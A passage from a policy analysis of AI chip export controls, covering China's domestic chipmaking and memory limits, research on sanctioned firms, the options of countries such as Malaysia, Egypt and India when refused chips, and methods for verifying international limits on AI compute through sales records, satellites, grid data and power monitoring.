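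The 1.6 million figure is Huawei's own target, so AEI is claiming only that lithography should not prevent Huawei from reaching it. A rough calculation supports this. If a wafer has room for 80 large AI dies and 20% of them work, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers. At 100 exposures per wafer, that is 10 million exposures, less than 5% of what the 90 machines could perform in theory. The conclusion would hold even if most of the machines were making other chips.

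Memory is a much tighter limit. Huawei's 910C accelerator combines two dies with eight stacks of HBM, so 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 accelerators and require 6.4 million stacks. Since December 2024, foreign makers have needed an American licence to sell HBM to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators, around a third of what the dies would allow.

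This lower estimate is more than a year old, and reliable figures for Chinese HBM are scarce. Huawei may still have foreign stacks in storage, and it has announced memory of its own design. But Counterpoint Research's market shares for the second quarter of 2026 include no Chinese HBM supplier, so CXMT's sales were probably still small.

Past shipments can also overstate what China's own factories can produce. AEI cites reports that Huawei shipped 800,000 accelerators in 2025, whereas Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Both figures could be roughly right, because most of the shipped accelerators used TSMC-made dies that Huawei had imported before sanctions took effect.

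Market share is also misleading, because the domestic share rises when imports fall, even if local factories produce nothing extra. CSIS cites a TrendForce projection that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Huawei is no longer the only such supplier, since Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own processors. But AEI puts China's total production at only 1–2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry.

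### China's own lithography machines

Chinese factories will eventually need domestic replacements for ASML's machines if suppliers stop selling and servicing them. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports planned output of the first Chinese immersion machines at about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025. The Chinese machines are less reliable than ASML's and depend on critical foreign parts, mostly from Japan. A Japanese ban on those parts could stop production, at least for a while.

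The EUV machine is much further from production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. The prototype, which fills almost an entire factory floor, could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip at the time of the report. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described it that way in August 2026. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028. The main obstacle is the mirrors, because the researchers have not been able to obtain optics like those Carl Zeiss makes for ASML.

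In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source. The company says 90% of the light source's components are Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's first machines for volume production needed about 250 watts, roughly 17 times as much. At 15 watts, each exposure would take far too long for a commercial factory.

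Experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Their doubt is compatible with the government's goal, since a prototype can produce a working chip long before anyone can manufacture with it. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first chips made with EUV in 2019. China could move faster because it knows the technology works and has ASML's designs to copy, but ASML could order parts from the best suppliers in the world.

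Announcements about these machines deserve some scepticism. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China may be publicising prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. These motives are less of a concern with the Shenzhen prototype, because China tried to keep it secret.

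The prototype shows two weaknesses in the controls. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines, some bought through intermediaries that hid the final customer, and they relied on engineers who had learned the technology at ASML. A ban on selling new EUV machines does not prevent either. Still, people familiar with the project told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips, and they presumably had little reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy.

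### What restricted companies did

Economists have tried to measure the effect of denial by comparing Chinese companies. The most carefully designed study concerns a much older US rule, which in 2007 began requiring licences for exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. BIS had proposed 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used data from 2000 to 2013 to compare companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the ones BIS dropped.

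Restricted companies' imports of the controlled goods from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. Their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, relative to the comparison group. Private companies accounted for most of the response. The period ends before the Big Fund, so the later chip subsidies are unlikely to explain the result.

Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods responded in a more focused way. Their patent applications in the affected technologies rose by 361%, but from a base of only about 0.02 per company per year, so the increase was 0.07. The research-spending result is also fragile. When Liu and colleagues matched each restricted company with a very similar one, the effect on spending was no longer statistically significant, although the effect on patents remained so.

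Studies of the Entity List disagree. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, identified 182 listed Chinese companies in a global patent database and compared those added from 2013 onwards with similar unlisted ones. Listing reduced their patents by 9.9%, or 14% when adjusted for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies in fields that supply the sanctioned ones patented slightly more, which fits the supplier result from 2007.

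Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found the opposite for listed companies themselves. Using data on firms traded on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, they report that patents and research spending rose. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, also matched similar companies, over 2015 to 2022, and found no increase in research spending. Publicly traded companies can raise money more easily than most, which might explain some of the disagreement.

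Part of it may also come from the choice of measure. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised research intensity, usually measured as research spending divided by sales, by 16.58% in the following year. But intensity can rise because sales fall. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, find that listed companies lose 58% of their revenue and a third of their employees on average, though most stay in business. For example, a company with 100 million yuan in sales might spend 10 million on research. If its sales then fell by 58% and its research intensity rose by 16.58%, it would look more innovative by this measure, but its research budget would have fallen by about half, to 4.9 million yuan.

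Evidence on switching suppliers is more consistent. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, studied monthly trade in 32 chip-related products from January 2017 to August 2024. After the United States tightened its controls, American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other producers, chiefly the European Union and Japan, rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. The increase became clear after roughly eight months and lasted. Some of it was probably stockpiling ahead of the Dutch and Japanese controls. Either way, Chinese factories responded to American denial largely by buying machines from other foreign suppliers.

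Together, these studies are thin evidence that denial built China's chip industry. None of them isolates the effect of the October 2022 controls on research at Chinese chip and equipment makers. Most measure patents or spending, and a company can file many patents without producing a machine that a factory would buy. Comparisons between companies also miss any effect the controls had on all of them at once, such as prompting Beijing to enlarge the Big Fund, which could be the most important effect.

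### Motive and means

CSIS concludes that the controls are catalysing a "more unified, urgent, and technologically ambitious push" for self-sufficiency. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, reply for AEI that the EUV ban has held and that older machines, still legal to sell to most Chinese buyers, explain Huawei's progress. The two think tanks differ partly because CSIS is mainly describing China's motive to build chips and AEI its means of doing so, and denial can strengthen the motive while weakening the means.

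Suppose denial raises spending by a fraction *e* and reduces what each yuan achieves by a fraction *a*. Progress then speeds up only if

(1 + *e*) × (1 − *a*) > 1

Liu and colleagues found a 49% rise in spending. With that increase, denial would speed up progress only if it reduced the productivity of spending by less than a third. The loss is probably smaller than a third in etching, because Chinese engineers can study foreign machines on their own production lines. It is probably larger in EUV, where they have neither a complete machine nor suitable mirrors.

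Chinese toolmakers have done best in etching and deposition, even though China has had the strongest motive to develop EUV lithography, the technology that suppliers have withheld most completely and for longest. This shows that a strong motive is not enough. It does not prove that denial slowed the project, because EUV is also harder than etching.

AEI is more convincing about the chips that China makes today. SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018 and never received it. Without the ban on EUV sales, SMIC would almost certainly be making better chips at lower cost. Huawei could also have kept ordering from TSMC if a separate American rule in 2020 had not stopped foreign factories from making its chips. The chips that critics cite as evidence that the controls backfired were mostly made on imported machines, so they show where the controls were incomplete. AEI wants the United States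 and its allies to close those gaps by restricting sales and servicing of capable DUV machines throughout China, much as the MATCH Act would.

CSIS has the better case on domestic toolmaking. If Chinese factories could have relied on foreign equipment, few would have risked buying from local suppliers so soon. The word "unified" is harder to defend, because some of China's leading chip executives have admitted that fragmentation is undermining the country's attempt to build an alternative to ASML, according to Tom's Hardware.

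The House Select Committee doubts that tighter controls would add much to China's motivation. Beijing already treats chipmaking equipment as a high priority, and Chinese toolmakers may have as much money as they can usefully spend. That is plausible for state funding but less so for private buyers, who might switch more of their orders to Chinese toolmakers if they expected to lose access to foreign machines.

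Any motive that denial created seems hard to reverse. When the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to CSIS, and reportedly planned to cap imports. Permission to buy one processor did not remove the fear of dependence that years of restrictions had created.

China would very probably have had a large, expensive chip programme without the controls, since it had the fund, the targets and the roadmap by 2015. Denial seems to have given the programme willing customers and made its EUV project more urgent, while reducing the number and quality of AI chips it has produced so far. A single licence refusal could give a third country the same motive, but would not give it several hundred DUV machines, a domestic market large enough to support its own toolmakers, or $100 billion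 to spend on them.

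## What third countries can do when access is refused

A government that loses access to the best AI chips, or expects to, has six main options. From roughly the cheapest to the most expensive, it can comply with the suppliers' conditions, stockpile chips, rent computing power abroad, buy Chinese chips, design chips for foreign factories to make, or build its own factories. Warnings about a backlash against export controls are usually about countries building their own factories, but few third countries could run one profitably.

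### What each option still depends on

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and its trade minister told operators to follow the November 2026 rule two days after Washington announced it (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The government also urged them to cut ties with seven companies that the United States had just blacklisted (Goh, *US AI chip blacklist*, 2026). It was already considering a law that would let officials monitor how data centres use advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

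Three days before the rule was announced, Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reported bankers as saying that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had already stalled. Nvidia then told server makers to hold shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia*. Wong (2026), in *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets*, thinks the whole data centre boom could collapse. That is probably too pessimistic about finished buildings, because American technology companies could rent the space that Chinese tenants give up.

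Stockpiling chips works only until they become outdated. It is hard to do during a shortage, and a large order from a country subject to export licensing would attract attention.

Most third countries can rent computing power, since the new remote-access rule does not cover their own companies. A Brazilian university, for example, can still rent Nvidia processors in Virginia or Tokyo. But renting gives the supplier states more control than buying does, because a cloud company knows who its customer is and can end the service in minutes. A chip installed in São Paulo keeps working after a dispute with the United States.

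A buyer of Chinese chips does not need an American firm to agree to the sale, but it depends instead on China and on the mostly foreign machines in Chinese factories. Chinese chips would also do little for Malaysian operators who have lost Chinese tenants, because those tenants came for Nvidia processors they could not buy at home and can already get Huawei's Ascend processors in China.

Designing a leading AI chip costs at least $500 million, and more than $700 million for the newest manufacturing processes, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A country that pays this no longer needs Nvidia, but it still needs foreign firms for fabrication, memory and packaging. CSIS warns that if American chips come with tracking features, buyers may turn to firms in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel that seem more neutral. Those firms might well win customers, but they would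 mostly use the same factories and memory suppliers as American chip designers, so Washington could still restrict exports of their chips through the FDPR.

Even a domestic factory would depend on foreign machines, engineers and spare parts. If suppliers have refused to sell a government chips for political reasons, it should expect them to refuse to sell it machines too.

| Option | Main cost | Who can still cut off supply |
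|---|---|---|
| Comply | Lost customers, less freedom of policy | All the present suppliers |
| Stockpile | Paying early for chips that age | Nobody, until the chips are obsolete |
| Rent abroad | Fees, less control over data | The cloud company and its government |
| Buy Chinese chips | Weaker chips, risk of US penalties | China, and indirectly its foreign toolmakers |
| Design chips | $500 million or more per leading design | Foreign factories, memory makers and packagers |
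| Build factories | Billions for older chips, tens of billions for leading ones | Makers of machines, parts and materials |

No option avoids every chokepoint for long. Buying Chinese chips comes closest, because to prevent this the supplier states would have to block a sale between two other countries.

### When is it worth building?

The decision to pay for a domestic supply can be put as a rough test. It is an illustration, not a published model. Let *q* be the chance of refusal that a government expects over the life of the investment, *L* the loss that a refusal would cause, and *K* the extra cost of its own supply compared with buying abroad. Building pays if

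*q* × *L* > *K*

Suppose a large economy would lose $40 billion if suppliers refused it access, and could secure its own supply for an extra $10 billion. Securing its own supply is worthwhile if it thinks the chance of refusal is above 25% (10 ÷ 40).

A smaller country might lose $4 billion if refused access but have to spend an extra $50 billion to build its own supply. Building would break even only if the chance of refusal were 50 ÷ 4, or 1,250%, which is impossible. Even if refusal were certain, the government would do better to accept the loss, unless it valued independence itself at more than $46 billion.

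Most third countries are closer to the second case, because *L* is smaller in a smaller economy while *K* is nearly the same. A chip factory needs the same machines and nearly as many engineers whether its home market has 5 million people or 500 million. Exports could spread the cost, but a new factory would have to win those sales from TSMC.

The test also overstates the case for building a factory because it assumes that domestic supply would prevent the whole loss. If the factory depended on foreign machines and prevented only half the loss, the large economy's break-even chance of refusal would double to 50%. Building also takes years, and the factory can't reduce the loss from a refusal that comes before it opens.

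Switching to another foreign supplier is far cheaper than building a factory. If Chinese chips would cost the smaller country an extra $1 billion and prevent the whole $4 billion loss, they are worth buying once the chance of refusal passes 25%. A government that could never justify a factory might therefore readily switch suppliers. If this is right, most resentful countries should order chips elsewhere, and very few should build leading-edge factories.

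### Two earlier refusals

In the mid-1980s, India tried to buy a Cray X-MP/24, one of the most powerful American supercomputers. The US government worried about nuclear and missile work and approved only a weaker model, the X-MP/14, for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it about 300 million rupees (roughly $20 million at the time) and three years to build an alternative. C-DAC unveiled its supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

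India built its computer from imported chips, so this is a less clear case of denial backfiring than it looks. The PARAM 8000 linked many transputers, British processors designed to work in parallel. Using imported chips kept *K* tiny, and *q* was close to 1 because the refusal had already happened, so the programme easily passed the test. Later PARAM machines used American processors, and the PARAM Rudra systems launched in 2024 combine Intel processors with Nvidia accelerators. More than three decades after the Cray dispute, India can design and assemble its own supercomputers, but it still buys the most important parts from the United States, which had refused it.

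It is also unclear how much the refusal caused. India's National Aerospace Laboratories had a parallel computer running by 1986, and researchers in many countries were then building fast machines out of cheap processors. The dispute probably gave C-DAC money and urgency for something Indian engineers would have tried anyway, perhaps more slowly.

Satellites are a better test of whether buyers switch suppliers. In March 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its arms-export rules, after a scandal over help that American companies had given China after failed rocket launches. The rules made it hard for operators to use cheap Chinese launches for satellites with American parts. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space developed a satellite without the controlled parts, and Chinese rockets launched several from 2005 onwards. By one widely quoted estimate, the American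 share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83% before the change to about 50% by 2008.

American satellite makers blamed the rules for the decline. Others pointed to the collapse in demand after the telecoms bust and to European manufacturers, which were already catching up with the help of government support. The share is also a noisy measure, because operators ordered only about 20 large commercial satellites a year. Each order was worth about five percentage points, so seven orders a year could account for the entire fall. The rules clearly created the market for satellites free of American parts, but that market was small, and the rules may explain only a modest part of the lost share.

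The satellites also contained some American parts. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over exports of controlled parts, some of which had ended up in Chinese satellites, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line.

In both cases, buyers who were refused got a substitute from another foreign supplier. The satellite buyers had an easier time than a country seeking AI chips would have today, because Europe already had a complete satellite industry and European governments were willing to let it sell. China is the only country outside the supplier states with anything comparable in AI chips.

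### Chip programmes and their motives

Third countries are nonetheless spending heavily on chips, but resentment and a wish for jobs or secure supplies could explain this equally well. If resentment were the main cause, we would expect programmes to begin after a refusal, target the refused chips, and avoid companies from the refusing country. The large programmes mostly do none of these things.

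India announced its $10 billion chip programme in December 2021, ten months before the broad American controls on China and more than three years before the AI Diffusion Rule put India in the middle tier. Its main factory project, which Tata is building with the Taiwanese company Powerchip, will make 28-nanometre and older chips for cars and appliances. Micron, an American firm, is another big beneficiary. For AI, the government has mostly subsidised access to Nvidia processors. The best evidence that India reacted to American policy is a smaller project. In early 2025, soon after the Diffusion Rule came out, India's technology minister said the country would have its own graphics processor within three to five years. The timing suggests a link, but the processor would almost certainly be made in a foreign factory.

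The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 followed shortages that had stopped car production. It aims to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The EU's auditors said in 2025 that 11.7% was more likely. Europe is partly a supplier itself, through ASML and Zeiss, but it buys its AI processors from the United States. Again, a plan to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers relied on attracting them. Europe's two most prominent factory projects belonged to TSMC and Intel, and Intel cancelled its German plant in 2025.

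The Gulf states have more cash than almost any other third country, and Abu Dhabi has already tried owning factories. In 2009 its state investment company took over the American chipmaker AMD's plants and turned them into GlobalFoundries, which later stopped developing manufacturing processes more advanced than 12 nanometres. A proposed factory in Abu Dhabi never went ahead. The Gulf's AI money now goes mainly to American chips. By mid-2025 the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had struck deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD processors, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

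Malaysia is trying to move into chip design, which pays better than the packaging and testing it has done for other companies since the 1970s. In a 2024 strategy, the government promised about $5 billion of public support for the chip industry, and in 2025 it agreed to pay the British firm Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training. The strategy came out before the United States capped Malaysia's chip purchases, so industrial policy is enough to explain it.

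These programmes are not evidence that controls have already driven third countries to make AI chips. Resentment could still become a motive, because the November 2026 rule is too recent to have changed any budget.

### Huawei's foreign customers

Orders for Chinese accelerators are a better measure, since a government that resents being refused access could place one within months. By September 2026 there had been many negotiations but hardly any confirmed sales.

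In July 2025 Huawei was offering its older Ascend 910B processors to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Each offer was for a few thousand chips at most, and according to Advisor Perspectives, none had led to a finalised deal. Huawei was not yet prepared to export the better 910C, because it could not make enough for customers in China.

Reports about Malaysia conflict. In May 2025 a deputy minister said that Ascend chips would power a national AI system. Her office withdrew the remarks within days, after the White House's AI adviser publicised them, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*). Yet TrendForce (2025) cites reports that the system ran on a server with eight Huawei processors and that its private backers planned for 3,000 high-performance chips by 2026. Huawei's statement and these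 reports could both be true if a reseller supplied the first few chips.

The Malaysian government then returned to the idea on a larger scale. In September 2026 it was leaning towards Huawei's 910C for a 2-billion-ringgit ($494 million) national project but had signed nothing, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). A purchase would make it the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese accelerators over American ones.

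The reported motives are mixed. The project is meant to give Malaysia more control over national data, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said the country does not want just to consume foreign technology. Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, also cites a person familiar with the talks who said the government saw the choice as purely commercial. A government that resented American policy would also have reason to say this. Still, Malaysia was considering Huawei two months before the November rule, so the rule can't be the cause.

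In August 2026, Huawei bid to build government data centres in Egypt within twelve months, using 2,008 Ascend chips, including 1,408 of its newer 950DT model. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, thinks the offer appealed mainly for its speed and probably lower price. The chips' combined raw computing power equalled only that of a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026). Even so, the State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, as Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*.

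Within weeks Egypt announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data centre using Nvidia technology (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). That price is too low to include a full set of chips, since a site that size could run something like 200,000 H100-class processors, which would cost about $8 billion at $40,000 each. The money may cover only the building or a first phase. Either way, the plan is far bigger than Huawei's, although Egypt could still buy from both. The Chinese bid seems to have helped Egypt mainly by prompting the American offer.

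### What holds the Chinese option back

The most obvious limit on buying from Huawei instead of Nvidia is supply. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. An order the size of Egypt's would take about 0.3% of that, so Huawei can fill a few showpiece orders abroad, but it cannot replace Nvidia for a large buyer. The Gulf's deals alone cover more processors than Huawei's planned output, and each is more powerful than an Ascend.

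Software is also an obstacle, especially for a country that hopes to train a leading model. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to Huawei's equivalent takes engineers whom few third countries have. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and had gone back to Nvidia for training. Running a finished model is easier, particularly a Chinese one that someone has already adapted to Ascend, so a ministry that only wants a chatbot on its own servers could probably manage with Huawei's chips.

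Using Huawei's Ascend chips also carries a legal risk. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using them "anywhere in the world" could break US export rules, because Huawei makes them with American technology. It dropped those words after China protested, but kept the warning that unapproved use of the 910B, 910C or 910D could bring penalties. China in turn threatened legal action against anyone who helped to implement the American measures, so a company in a third country could face US penalties for using the chips or Chinese legal action for complying with the US warning.

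As with the end-use checks in China and Russia, the pressure works best on countries with a lot of American business to lose. According to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. If buying Huawei chips raised the chance of losing business on that scale by two percentage points, the expected loss would be $600 million, more than the whole $494 million project. Investment overstates what Malaysia would lose, since much of it pays for imported equipment. But even with $10 billion at stake, a rise of five points would cancel out the project's value.

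The threat of losing access to American chips keeps buyers away from Huawei only while they still expect to get those chips. If the United States did refuse them, it would lose most of its influence over what they bought next.

The November rule may also make Ascend chips scarcer abroad until production grows. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that computing power rented overseas makes up more than a fifth of China's total, according to EconoTimes. Chinese developers who lose that access will want more domestic chips, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, is already looking to Chinese chipmakers for a replacement. Malaysia and Egypt would then be competing with those developers for the same chips.

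## Verifying computing power that outsiders did not supply

Nvidia knows who bought its processors, even if it doesn't always know where they went. Foreign governments have no such record of the Ascend chips that Huawei makes for developers in China, and can only estimate how many there are. An export control can work despite that gap, but a limit on dangerous AI development cannot, because each country that obeys the limit needs to know that no other country is using uncounted chips to break it.

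Refusing to sell chips does not provide that knowledge. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem with income tax. Employers withhold tax from wages, which prevents most evasion, but the tax office still audits people to find what withholding missed. Export controls resemble withholding, and without an audit they invite covert evasion.

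*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the audit into checks on declared data centres and a search for undeclared chips. A government that wants to cheat will do so wherever it is less likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% in hidden ones, their chance of catching a deliberate violation is about 30%.

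### How a counting error becomes a training run

A country's stock of AI chips equals the chips it imported plus those it made, minus those it exported or scrapped. Outsiders have to estimate each number, and every error carries over into the total.

Suppose a country has imported 1 million chips and suppliers' records are accurate to within 2%, so up to 20,000 chips could be missing from the count. The country has also made 200,000 chips itself, but outsiders can estimate that number only to within 50%, so up to 100,000 more could be missing. Domestic chips would then account for five-sixths of the uncertainty, though they are only a sixth of the stock.

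Now suppose those 100,000 chips exist and someone uses them for one training run. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and real training achieves perhaps 40% of that. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

By outside estimates, training xAI's Grok 4, a leading model in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The uncounted chips could therefore train a model a little short of the 2025 frontier, but the frontier has since moved. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis had about 770,000 processors in July 2026, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOₓ) emissions from space* (2026). Even if each ran only as fast as an H100, they could perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, nearly eight times as many as the uncounted chips could.

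A covert project of this size could overtake everyone else if a treaty had stopped companies from building, but would not if they were free to continue. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The run in the example is about 350 times the strictest limit and a third of the loosest.

A covert project could also run for longer than 100 days. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a formula for the longest run worth starting, beyond which a later start with better chips and methods would overtake it:

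*T* = 1 ÷ (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware value for money, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates *T* is about four and a half months, but a treaty that slowed all three would raise it to about two years. In two years even the 20,000 missing imports could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as many as Grok 4 needed, so a small counting error matters more the better a treaty works at slowing AI.

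The example is a worst case in other ways. An error of 100,000 means that up to 100,000 chips could be missing, but it is not evidence that any are. Someone would also have to bring the chips together and supply about 130 megawatts of power, based on the figure for 100,000 H100s in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The Hudson Institute also says that Huawei's latest chip is still slower than an H100.

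The 50% error is realistic, though. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000 Nvidia B300 processors, a range of about 44% either side of the midpoint. Outsiders know where the factories are, but they can't see yields from above, and a factory with a 40% yield makes twice as many working chips as one with a 20% yield.

The 2% error on imports is far too small for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025.

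### What outsiders can learn without permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods by the access they need. Some work from a distance, some require inspectors to enter a building, and others depend on features inside the chips.

Verification can start with sales records. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would collect several years of them from chipmakers, including Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. The United States can order Nvidia to hand over its records, but only China can order Huawei to. Customs data and bank transfers can fill some gaps for imported chips, but they reveal much less about a chip made in China for a Chinese data centre, because it never crosses a border.

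Satellites can be used to look for data centres without anyone's consent, but they reliably find only those above 10 megawatts, a limit Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers, which only 3% of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. In one test, a classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

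That is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owners are trying to hide them. The top of that range matches the 100,000 uncounted chips in the example.

Satellites can also measure pollution. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOₓ) emissions from space* used a NASA instrument that scans the contiguous United States every hour to detect exhaust from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. South Korea operates a similar instrument over Asia. This method can reveal a data centre's private power station, but it can't reveal a site that runs on grid electricity, because such a site has no exhaust of its own.

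Spies, intercepted messages and informants can in principle find a site of any size. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects involve many people who might talk. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. Leaks are becoming a less reliable means of detection as AI takes over more of the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that AI projects seem harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with much of a physical footprint.

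Intelligence is also hard to use as proof for other governments. If the United States told Brazil that China had a hidden data centre, Brazil would have to trust the claim or ask for sources that the United States would not reveal. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong reason to expose the other. That might work if one of them committed a violation, but less well if both preferred to keep quiet.

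### What needs the host country's help

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall studied whether the American grid could reveal a group of 16 H100s, the largest group the draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households, and runs day and night. Most businesses use far less power when closed, so a site with its own meter would usually stand out.

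Canada offers a good precedent. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 farms operated at the peak, each drawing about as much power as 16 H100s. The utility, BC Hydro, looked for gaps between the power entering each part of its network and the power that customers' meters recorded. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

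Some sites would not stand out in the data, so Parshall also calculates how many buildings inspectors would have to visit at random. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 of the smallest sites, hidden among roughly 235,000 candidate buildings. Each visit would have a 0.055% chance of finding one, so inspectors would need about 5,400 visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Spread over two years, that is 2,700 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that American workplace-safety inspectors make. A smaller violation is harder to catch because it uses fewer sites. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of finding one.

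These results are encouraging for a government policing its own territory. Parshall limits them to the domestic case, where inspectors trust the grid and meter data, and leaves out off-grid power. A foreign inspector in China would depend on Chinese utilities for the data and on Chinese officials for permission to enter 5,400 buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments would share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. That may be true, but they would still have to agree to cooperate.

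Inspecting a chip factory would do more to reduce the uncertainty about domestic production. An inspector could count the wafers going in and the working chips coming out, which would establish the yield. In the example, cutting the error on domestic chips from 50% to 5% would remove 90,000 of the 120,000 uncertain chips, while perfect import records would remove only 20,000.

Counting chips does not show what they are computing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a building's power use can reveal training. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions produces no such rhythm. In simulations, a simple power meter detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a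 false alarm rate of 1%.

Operators can disguise the rhythm, but the most effective method that Kimpson and colleagues found would still fail in at least 87% of cases over a day of monitoring. It would also roughly double the computing power needed for the same result, or more than triple it. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from a model of a data centre, and nobody has yet tried the detector on a real one. The meter also has to be outside the operator's control, so inspectors would need permission to install and guard it.

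More detailed checks would need even more access. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying compliance with rules on data-centre AI could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme would put monitoring hardware in data centres and use a jointly verified facility to analyse the results without exposing company secrets. No supplier could impose this scheme on an unwilling country.

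### Could the chips report on themselves?

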